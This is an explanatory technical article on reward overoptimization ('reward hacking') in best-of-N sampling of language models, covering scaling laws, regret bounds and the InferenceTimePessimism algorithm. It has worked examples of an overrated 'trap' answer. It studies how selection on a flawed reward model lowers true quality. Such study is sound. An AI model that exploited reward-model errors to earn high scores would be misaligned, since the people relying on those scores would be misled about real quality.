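# "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?": reward hacking in best-of-N sampling and the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm

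## Best-of-N sampling and the scaling laws of reward overoptimization

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the base policy (π_ref), answers the same prompt N times, a second program scores the answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. For each prompt x, the base policy defines a probability distribution over possible answers y, and each sample is an independent draw from it. The scorer is usually a reward model (r̂), a neural network trained to predict how good people would find an answer. The procedure has no access to an answer's true reward (r*), which is its actual quality. Reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when stronger selection on r̂ keeps raising the score while r* falls.

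The method takes almost no effort to set up, but generating N answers takes roughly N times as much compute as generating one. The extra compute can improve results. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web, outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting the model itself until its answers score higher), perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. In the methodology notes of its September 2025 model announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic describes sampling several attempts at each of 500 software problems, discarding those that broke existing tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The success rate rose from 77.2% to 82.0%, though some of the gain came from the test filter. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning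 from Human Feedback* adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Developers also use the same selection step in training, by fine-tuning models on the top-scoring answers.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is a good answer, but best-of-N still has to select it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore attributes the practical value of best-of-N to the method used to compare candidates, which is usually the reward model.

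### The score and its errors

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so reward models learn from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give the standard recipe. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model then ties the choice to a hidden score:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

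A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor thing to maximize. Best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring of N answers rather than a typical one, and that answer may score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A larger N gives more chances to draw an overrated answer.

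How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. In the mildest case, the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected gain in true reward is then the gain in score multiplied by the variance of true reward divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. More selection never lowers expected true reward in this case.

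For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse near the top of the scale. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example: if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, get the same effect from a very small model. Take a problem with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Let right answers score higher on average, but let the scores of wrong answers be more spread out. With two samples the averages decide, and selection helps. The maximum of N Gaussian draws, however, grows roughly like the mean plus the spread times √(2 log N), so for large enough N the group with the wider spread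 wins whatever its mean. The crossover comes near

N = exp( (gap in means)² / (2 × (gap in spreads)²) ).

If wrong answers score one point lower on average and their spread is a quarter of a point wider, the crossover is at about 3,000 samples. If the spread is half a point wider, the crossover drops to about 7. Yano and colleagues offer the formula as a rough scale, not as the exact best N, but the crossover is so sensitive to the spread that a universal safe value of N seems unlikely. Other combinations of means and spreads in their analysis give steady improvement, steady decline, or a dip followed by a recovery.

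### Measuring how hard one has selected

To compare experiments, researchers need a measure of how far selection has moved the output away from the base policy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π it is the average, over answers y drawn from π, of

log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, if we sample from the base policy until an answer falls in a set that has probability 1/100 under that policy, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base policy.

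Best-of-N does something close to taking the top 1/N of the distribution, which suggests a divergence of log N. The formula in general use is a little smaller:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base policy, give each answer a rank u between 0 (worst score) and 1 (best), so that a single draw from the base policy has a uniform rank. The highest of N such ranks has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-N, which is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. This is 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 3.2 for 64, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. Best-of-N therefore moves away from the base policy slowly, since each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

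The derivation holds only if no answer turns up twice. Papers treated the formula as an equality for years, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but selection can at most return the better answer every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2 (about 0.69 nats) from the base policy.

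The error is small when every answer is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ. At N = 1,000, this guarantees an overshoot below 0.02 nats if δ is under about one in a hundred million, a condition that long free-form text can easily meet but a one-word answer cannot. The correction has little effect on older plots of reward against best-of-N divergence, because their horizontal axis is a relabelling of N. It matters more when someone interprets the formula's value as an actual distance.

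### The 2022 scaling law

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of the rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They could then select answers by proxy score and measure their gold score at every N.

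The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the base policy's average gold score set to zero, the best-of-N curves fit

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues connect α to ordinary noise, which reduces every gain, and β mostly to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. They chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula also fit the new data, which is a much better test than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

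With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the law peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or N of about 147.

| N | KL by the formula (nats) | Gold gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, 60,000 samples do barely better than four. The curve is also very flat near its peak, where anywhere from 16 to 1,000 samples gets at least nine-tenths of the available gain. A moderately wrong N therefore lowers quality only slightly, though it may waste compute.

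Both constants varied smoothly with proxy size, roughly logarithmically, and β was smaller for larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the relationship. A larger base policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from selection because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

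They also ran reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The curve had a slightly different form, d(α − β log d), and reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is not a comparable measure of optimization across the two methods. They then tried the standard safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence subtracted from the reward during training. The penalty made the run settle sooner, an effect "akin to early stopping", but did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

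More recent results from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) fit that reading. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, they trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a KL penalty. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and by the end 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. In one exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. A flat gold curve may therefore mean only that the penalty stopped the policy before it reached the point where the gold score declines.

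Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 experiment is limited because it uses a gold model in place of people. The setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want, so the curves capture one source of overoptimization but miss this one.

### How the number of comparisons sets the ceiling

The missing formula for data arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the attainable gain in true reward grows as

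√( min{ KL budget, log(number of comparisons) } ).

The theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in average reward is bounded by the smaller of two limits. First, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats can raise average reward by at most σ√(2K), however good its information, if the base policy contains no information about rewards. The second limit comes from the data. Each comparison involves two answers, so the dataset carries information about at most twice as many answers as it has comparisons, and the best of m Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a scorer that come within a constant factor of the bound, even when the labels are noisy. They advise increasing the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm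 of the number of comparisons.

Under this law, gain grows very slowly with data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, so if gain were simply proportional to the square root of the logarithm, 500 times the data would increase it by about 40%.

For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-N on 128 fresh prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold gain across N. With noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold ranking, it explained about 95% to 96%.

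These fits convincingly rule out fast growth but are less decisive about the exact form. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in the number of comparisons explained 57% of the variation and a plain square root 80%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, almost as much as the square root of the logarithm (99.2%), and did slightly better than it once the labels were noisy. The square root of the logarithm fit better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger proxies with clean labels, and each fit rests on ten trained models. The Gaussian assumption is also an idealization. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, gold scores were skewed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. It is mildly reassuring that the law fits anyway, but the reason it does is unexplained.

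The theorem also puts an upper limit on the gain, but it doesn't show that true reward eventually declines. The scorer in its construction outputs the expected true reward given the data, so the selected answer's true reward equals its score on average, and increasing N can't lower the expected true reward. Trained reward models lack this property, which is why the 2022 curve eventually falls.

Both experiments used one fixed selection rule, which was to return the answer with the highest score. The curves show how this rule performs as N grows. They suggest stopping near the peak, but finding the peak required a gold model that ordinary users do not have. The curves do not show whether a different rule, given the same N answers and the same flawed scores, would suffer the same decline. Answering that question requires a proof of what best-of-N cannot do at large N and an alternative to compare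 it with. One such alternative is the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm, which discounts high scores that the reward model may have got wrong.

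## Why best-of-N can fail at large N

A fair comparison of selection rules has to fix how wrong the scores may be and what information each rule receives. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) does this with its sample-and-evaluate framework. An algorithm receives one prompt and may draw N answers from the base policy. For each answer y, it receives the score r̂(y) and the likelihood π_ref(y), the probability that the base policy gives that answer. It has no other access to the reward model or the base policy, and N measures how much computation it uses. Best-of-N selects an answer using only the scores, not the likelihoods.

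The true reward r*(y) lies between 0 and a known maximum, R_max. It could stand for human preference, or for whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm never observes it, so any guarantee needs an assumption about how closely r̂ follows r*. Huang and colleagues use the mean squared error:

ε_RM² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over answers y drawn from π_ref

The reward model error, ε_RM, is the square root of this average. The average is taken over the base policy's own answers, so a mistake about a rare answer adds little to it. If the reward model overrates an answer with probability q by Δ, that adds only qΔ² to ε_RM². Even when ε_RM is 0.01, the reward model can overrate a one-in-10,000 answer by a full point. Most of best-of-N's failures come from rare, overrated answers like this one.

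Performance means performance relative to a comparator policy (π*), which is any policy that one would like to match. Regret is the expected true reward of the comparator minus that of the algorithm. (Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to expected reward as the measure and prefer win rate, the probability that an answer is truly better than one from a reference model.)

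Matching a comparator is harder when the base policy seldom gives the comparator's answers. Two coefficients measure this:

C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π*

C∞ = largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all answers

If the comparator always gives the same answer, and the base policy gives that answer a tenth of the time, C and C∞ are both 10. They differ when the comparator occasionally gives answers that the base policy almost never gives, because these answers can make C∞ very large while adding little to C, which is an average.

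### A limit on every algorithm

Some regret is unavoidable however many samples an algorithm draws. Proposition 2.3 in the paper takes any algorithm and any attainable value of C from 16 upwards. It then constructs a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε_RM, and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C, for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

With C = 100 and ε_RM = 0.01, this is 0.025. N does not appear in the formula.

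The proof uses a reward model r̂ that scores every answer zero, so the algorithm's output distribution π̂ depends only on the base policy. The true reward is then chosen to be high for answers that the comparator π* produces more often than the algorithm does and low for the others, differing from r̂ by as much as the permitted error ε_RM allows. The resulting regret is ε_RM times a measure of the distance between π* and π̂.

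The proof still needs a comparator far from the algorithm. If the algorithm has moved far from the base policy, the comparator is the base policy. Otherwise, it is a policy that puts extra weight on rare answers. An algorithm can therefore do worse than the comparator by relying on the scores too much or too little, and the data are not enough to determine which mistake it is making.

No developer would deploy a reward model that scores everything zero, and a particular reward model may allow much better results than the proposition suggests, because the proposition only limits what can be guaranteed from ε_RM and C alone. We can still use it to judge best-of-N by checking whether best-of-N's regret also shrinks in proportion to ε_RM.

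### The two terms in the best-of-N bound

Theorem 3.1 answers with an upper bound. Once N is larger than a constant times C · log(R_max/ε_RM), best-of-N satisfies, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²).

As N grows, the first term, the loss from failing to draw a good enough answer, shrinks, while the second, the loss from trusting a wrong score, increases.

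To derive the first term, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a hypothetical rejection sampler that has access to the comparator π* and approximates it using the same N answers. The sampler goes through the answers in order and accepts each with probability π*(y)/π_ref(y) divided by a cap M, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds M. If M is low, the sampler produces answers with ratios above M too rarely. The average ratio under π* is C, so by Markov's inequality such answers make up at most a fraction C/M of those drawn from π*. If M is high, the sampler may reject every answer. Each draw has only about a 1/M chance of acceptance, so the chance of rejecting all N is about e^(−N/M). Setting M to N divided by a logarithm makes this second error negligible and leaves the first at roughly C/N times the logarithm.

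Best-of-N has no access to π*, but it picks the answer with the highest r̂ score from the same N answers, so its choice scores at least as high as the imitator's. Its r̂ score is therefore nearly as high as the comparator's, or higher.

The remaining step is from scores to true rewards, and this is where the second term comes from. Best-of-N can return an answer only if that answer is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N · π_ref(y). So best-of-N makes no answer more than N times likelier than the base policy does. Write w(y) for this likelihood ratio. The average error on the answers that best-of-N returns is then

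average of w · |r̂ − r*| under π_ref ≤ √(average of w² under π_ref) · √(average of (r̂ − r*)² under π_ref) ≤ √N · ε_RM.

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the average of w² under the base policy equals the average of w under best-of-N, and w is at most N. The comparator's answers also have some scoring error, but only about √(C · ε_RM²), which is smaller because N exceeds C.

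The √N growth depends on measuring error as an average. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of error measures that ranges from the mean squared error to the largest squared error on any answer. If the largest error is small, best-of-N cannot lose much by trusting the scores, whatever N is. But although a developer can estimate an average error from a sample of answers, the sample gives little information about the worst error among answers too rare to appear in it.

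### The best N and the rate it gives

Best-of-N has only one setting, and that setting has to do two jobs. A large N finds good answers, and a small N limits the damage from scoring errors. Taking R_max = 1 and ignoring logarithms, the two terms in the bound are equal at

N = (C/ε_RM)^(2/3), where the regret is about (C · ε_RM²)^(1/3).

For fixed C, this regret scales as ε_RM^(2/3), whereas the limit in Proposition 2.3 scales as ε_RM. Reducing ε_RM to an eighth of its value therefore reduces the limit to an eighth, but the best-of-N regret guarantee only to a quarter.

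Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound, so a better proof cannot close this gap. Its example has infinitely many answers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The base policy gives answer i with probability 3/4^i. The comparator gives it with probability 1/2^i for i up to some number I, and beyond I the ratio of the comparator's probability to the base policy's stays constant. Up to I, this ratio doubles from one answer to the next while the comparator's probability halves, so each answer adds one third to C. With I = 20, C is below 8 and C∞ is above a million.

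The proof then assigns rewards in one of two ways:

- All the value lies in answers so rare that N draws will probably miss them. The comparator gives these answers with a probability of order 1/N, and no algorithm can find them often enough to keep up. Regret is at least of order 1/N.
- One answer with base probability of about 1/N has the highest score, but the reward model overrates it by an amount of order √(N · ε_RM²). Best-of-N has a good chance of drawing this answer and always selects it when it does. Regret is at least of order √(N · ε_RM²), apart from logarithmic factors.

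Best-of-N does badly on the first problem when N is small and on the second when N is large. Setting N to about ε_RM^(−2/3) minimizes the larger of the two losses, and both are then about ε_RM^(2/3).

The theorem shows that for any N a developer chooses from C and ε_RM alone, there are rewards for which best-of-N fails. It does not show that there is a single problem on which every N fails, so someone who could measure true reward and tune N for each prompt might do better than the theorem suggests. But Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

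Best-of-N does better when C∞ is small. In that case the imitation argument can set the cap M equal to C∞ and lose nothing to it, so the first term falls exponentially. Theorem 3.4 states that for N of at least C∞, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R_max · e^(−N/C∞) + √(N · ε_RM²).

Choosing N near C∞ · log(R_max/ε_RM) gives regret of about √(C∞ · ε_RM²) times the square root of a logarithm. Apart from the logarithm, the regret is again proportional to ε_RM, and if C∞ is close to C, it nearly matches the lower bound on regret for any algorithm.

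That condition holds when answers are simply right or wrong and the comparator is the base policy restricted to its right answers. If right answers have total probability p under the base policy, every likelihood ratio is either 1/p or 0, so C and C∞ both equal 1/p. On a mathematics problem with a checkable final answer, a cleverer algorithm should therefore improve little on best-of-N with a well-chosen N. For graded quality in long free-form text, Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be far larger than C, which would make the guarantee in Theorem 3.4 nearly useless.

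Theorem 3.4 still contains the √(N · ε_RM²) term, so a small C∞ improves the best achievable result but does not make a large N safe. A separate construction in the paper's appendix proves this with only three answers.

### A three-answer example

The numbers below adapt that construction. They are an illustration and do not come from the paper. The base policy gives a good answer, a trap or a null answer:

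| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Trap | 0.0005 | 0.684 | 1 |
| Null | 0.8995 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model looks very accurate. It underrates the good answer by 0.022, overrates the trap by 0.316, and rates the null answer correctly. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.022² + 0.0005 × 0.316², or about 0.0001, so ε_RM is about 0.01. The comparator always gives the good answer, so C and C∞ are both 10.

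Best-of-N returns the trap whenever it draws one, and loses 0.316. If it draws neither a trap nor a good answer, it loses the full point. Otherwise it loses nothing. Its regret is therefore

0.8995^N + 0.316 × (1 − 0.9995^N).

| N | Chance that all draws are null | Chance of returning the trap | Average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.639 | 0.35 |
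| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.974 | 0.013 |
| 62 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.977 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 39% | 0.987 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 99% | 1.000 | 0.31 |

Regret is lowest at N = 62. Under Theorem 3.4, N should be near C∞ · log(1/ε_RM), which is 46 if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to one. Regret at N = 46 is 0.015, so this is a good choice, but calculating it requires knowing C∞.

As N grows from 62 to 10,000 samples, the average score rises by 0.023 while the average true reward falls by 0.30. A developer who watched only the scores would see nothing wrong. Testing the reward model beforehand might not reveal the problem, since a test set of 1,000 fresh answers would miss the trap 61% of the time.

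Regret in this example levels off at 0.316, because best-of-N can do no worse than return the trap every time. On any single problem with bounded rewards, regret can't grow forever. The theorem's √N lower bound keeps growing because its construction uses a different problem for each N, with a trap that becomes rarer and more overrated as N grows. The trap in this example has the probability that the construction uses for N = 1,000. At that N, √(N · ε_RM²) is also 0.316, and best-of-N's regret is 39% of that.

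### The theorem and the measured scaling laws

The bound allows the same rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, and the explanations are similar. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike the training data, and in the theorem the loss in quality comes from answers that are rare under the base policy. The theorem and the scaling law describe different things, though, so the theorem is not a derivation of the law.

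In terms of N rather than KL divergence, the negative term in the measured law grows roughly like log N, while the theorem's penalty grows like √N. From 1,000 samples to 60,000, the KL divergence increases by a factor of about 1.7 and √N by a factor of nearly 8. These results are compatible because the theorem only limits how bad the regret can be, and a trained reward model's errors need not fall where they do the most harm. Gao and colleagues note that their fitted formula implies an unlimited loss as optimization continues, which cannot happen if true reward is bounded. The theorem's bound also stops being informative once N exceeds (R_max/ε_RM)², because √(N · ε_RM²) is then greater than R_max. In the three-answer example, this happens at about 10,000 samples.

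KL divergence is too coarse a measure to connect the two results. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that when best-of-N selects by the true reward, its gain over the base policy is at most R_max · √(KL/2). The inequality limits losses to the same amount, so it can't be used to predict whether selecting by a flawed score will help or hurt. Beyond about 19 samples, the limit exceeds R_max and no longer rules out any possible gain or loss.

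The scaling law also differs from the theorem in that it describes mean reward over many prompts, while the theorem concerns the worst case for one. On prompts with no trap, reward may rise steadily with N, while on others it may peak at a few dozen samples and then fall sharply. The average over these prompts could be a smooth curve with a broad, flat peak. The N at that peak gives the best average reward of any fixed N, but it may be far too large for some prompts.

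The theorem and the experimental results do not imply each other. The theorem does not predict a decline for every imperfect reward model, because in the purely Gaussian case ε_RM is positive but quality never falls. Experiments show that trained reward models do produce a decline, but curves from a handful of reward models cannot establish the ε_RM^(2/3) rate or any other worst-case limit. The curves also do not test the bound, because a test would need ε_RM and C for each prompt.

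## InferenceTimePessimism: the algorithm, its guarantee and the authors' experiments

Best-of-N uses N both to find good answers and to limit the damage from wrong scores. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N only to find good answers and adds a parameter, β, that limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. A developer can then choose β according to how unreliable the scores are and make N as large as the compute budget allows.

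### The algorithm

For a single prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β), and find the threshold λ at which the N weights average 1.
3. Draw up to N fresh answers, one at a time. Accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β is the largest weight that any answer could have. Return the first accepted answer.
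4. If all N are rejected, return one more draw from the base policy.

Finding λ takes little computation. The average weight falls steadily as λ rises, so only one value of λ works. If k of the N answers score above it, then λ is the average score of those k answers minus βN/k. The algorithm sorts the scores and tries each k until the resulting λ has exactly k scores above it.

An answer that scores below λ has zero weight, so step 3 never accepts it. Above λ, the weight grows linearly with the score. Apart from the small chance of reaching step 4, the algorithm returns each answer with probability equal to its base probability times its weight. Dividing by M keeps the acceptance probabilities at or below one and means the algorithm accepts about one draw in M.

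When β is small, λ is close to the top score, so the algorithm almost always returns a top-scoring answer. As β grows large, λ drops below every score, all the weights get close to one, and the output becomes nearly the same as the base policy's.

The sample-and-evaluate framework also supplies each answer's likelihood, but InferenceTimePessimism doesn't use it, so it can't detect when a high-scoring answer is rare. It protects against rare, overrated answers by capping every weight at M, which is at most 1 + R_max/β. An answer that is rare enough under the base policy therefore stays rare, however high its score.

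### Why the weights amount to pessimism

These weights are the exact solution to an optimization problem. Among all policies π, they give the one that maximizes

(average of r̂ under π) − β · D(π), where D(π) = ½ · average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² under π_ref.

D is the χ² divergence of π from the base policy. It equals (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π, so the penalty grows with the average likelihood ratio of π's answers.

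Moving a little probability onto answer y adds r̂(y) to the average score and β · w(y) to the penalty, per unit of probability. At the optimum, the net gain r̂(y) − β · w(y) must be the same for every answer the policy gives, because otherwise shifting probability between two of them would improve the total. If λ is this common value, then w(y) = (r̂(y) − λ)/β, which is the straight line. Answers that score below λ get no probability.

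The penalty is also the right size to cover the errors in the scores. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error on the answers that π gives is at most √(C_π · ε_RM²), and this is at most β · C_π/2 + ε_RM²/(2β) for any β. Therefore

true reward of π ≥ (average of r̂ under π) − β · C_π/2 − ε_RM²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every policy, and β · C_π/2 differs from the χ² penalty only by a constant. Maximizing the penalized score therefore maximizes a lower bound on true reward. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, call this principle pessimism in the face of uncertainty.

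The use of χ² regularization for alignment came from an earlier training method, χPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) obtained χPO by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a language model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. Where DPO uses log z, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio z, χPO uses z + log z. It keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, which invalidates the algebra that lets DPO do without a reward model. InferenceTimePessimism has a reward model and can reject answers, so it uses the pure χ² penalty. It also solves the problem separately for each prompt, without changing the base policy's parameters.

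### The three-answer example again

The three-answer example has a good answer (base probability 0.1), an overrated trap (0.0005) and a worthless null answer. With ε_RM = 0.01 and C = 10, the theoretically recommended β is ε_RM/√C, or 0.00316. The illustrative calculation below does not come from the paper and assumes that λ is known exactly, whereas InferenceTimePessimism estimates it from its draws.

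The weights average 1 when

0.1 × (0.978 − λ)/β + 0.0005 × (1 − λ)/β = 1,

which gives λ = 0.947. The null answer scores 0, so its weight is zero. The good answer has a weight of 9.9 and the trap has a weight of 16.9. The trap still gets the larger weight, but 16.9 × 0.0005 is only 0.0084, so the algorithm returns the trap 0.84% of the time. Each trap costs 0.316, which makes the regret about 0.003 when N is large. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples, by comparison, makes the trap nearly 2,000 times likelier than it is under the base policy.

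| N | Regret of best-of-N | Regret of InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.003 |

InferenceTimePessimism does worse than best-of-N at small N because it accepts only about 6% of draws. With 10 draws, it usually accepts none and returns an ordinary answer from the base policy. It does better from about 100 draws, and its final regret is about a quarter of best-of-N's lowest regret, which is 0.011 at N = 62.

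A wide range of β works well here. With large N, regret is about 0.005 or less for every β between 0.001 and 0.098. At β = 0.0001 the algorithm gives too much weight to the small gap between the top two scores, and regret rises to 0.036. At β = 0.2 it starts accepting null answers, and regret rises to 0.46.

### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 extends this to any problem. If N is at least a constant times (R_max/β) · log(R_max/(β · ε_RM)), then, up to a constant factor,

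regret ≤ √(C · ε_RM²) + β · C + ε_RM²/β.

The term √(C · ε_RM²) accounts for answers from the comparator that the reward model may underrate. The term β · C is the loss from caution, since a larger β keeps the algorithm closer to the base policy and further from the comparator. The term ε_RM²/β is the harm that overrated answers can still do, and it shrinks as β grows. N does not appear on the right-hand side.

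When λ is known exactly, the bound follows from the lower bound on true reward. The algorithm's policy has at least as high a penalized score as the comparator, so its true reward can fall short of the comparator's by at most √(C · ε_RM²) + β · C/2 + ε_RM²/(2β). Most of the remaining proof shows that an estimated λ is close enough and that step 3 almost always accepts a response.

Setting β = ε_RM/√C makes the terms equal, and the guarantee becomes a constant times √(C · ε_RM²). It is therefore proportional to ε_RM, unlike the general best-of-N guarantee. It also matches the limit that Proposition 2.3 sets for every algorithm, up to the constant, which is 2 in the exact case and ¼ in the limit.

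InferenceTimePessimism needs more samples to achieve its better rate. With the best β, it needs N of order √C · R_max/ε_RM, ignoring logarithms, while a tuned best-of-N needs a number that grows as ε_RM^(−2/3). If ε_RM is 0.001 and we ignore every other factor, that is 1,000 samples for InferenceTimePessimism and 100 for best-of-N. Theorem 4.2 shows that no algorithm can achieve that rate without similar growth in N. For any N up to about 1/ε_RM, there is a problem with a small C on which every algorithm has regret of at least order 1/N. With 100 samples and an ε_RM of 0.001, regret can therefore be around 0.01, ten times the reward model error.

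These results give rates, and the constants in the proof are too loose for setting N in practice. In the three-answer example, the proof's explicit condition requires about 220,000 draws, although a few hundred are enough if λ is known.

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm scaling-monotonic, meaning that for a fixed β, its performance guarantee holds at every sufficiently large N. Performance at those N can't drop below the guaranteed level, but it can still fall as N grows if it starts out above that level, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In the conference's lay summary, they write that more compute "never hurts quality", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The guaranteed level can be far below actual performance. In the three-answer example, the exact-λ guarantee permits a regret of 0.063, more than 20 times the actual regret.

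Choosing β is the harder practical problem. The best value depends on C and ε_RM, which both vary from prompt to prompt. C involves an unknown comparator, and ε_RM involves the unobserved true reward. A developer who could estimate only ε_RM might set β equal to it. The bound is then about C · ε_RM, which is worse by a factor of √C but still proportional to the reward model error. In the χPO paper, Huang and colleagues describe the same compromise for training and add that it is unclear how to find the best β from data. InferenceTimePessimism still improves on best-of-N in the worst case, because no choice of N gives best-of-N the √C · ε_RM rate, even if the developer knows both C and ε_RM.

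### Why a KL penalty is not enough

The standard KL penalty leads to a different policy, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r̂(y)/β). Other researchers had already used rejection sampling to draw from this policy, so why use χ² instead?

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, while the χ² divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a likelihood ratio of 10, and one that always gives the trap has a ratio of 2,000. Switching from the good answer to the trap raises the score by 0.022. It also raises the KL divergence by log 200, or 5.3 nats, but at β = 0.00316 this adds a penalty of only 0.017, so the KL-penalized score still rises. The best KL-penalized policy at this β gives the trap 84% of the time. The same switch raises the χ² divergence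 by 995, which adds a penalty of 3.1, far more than the gain in score.

Raising β to 0.05 would fix this case, giving the KL-penalized policy a regret of about 0.002, as good as the χ² version. The argument against KL therefore depends on harder problems. In the χPO paper, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the χ² method has a tight guarantee for some β, but DPO, which uses a KL penalty, is either too greedy or too cautious at every β. This is consistent with the KL penalty's disappointing results in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

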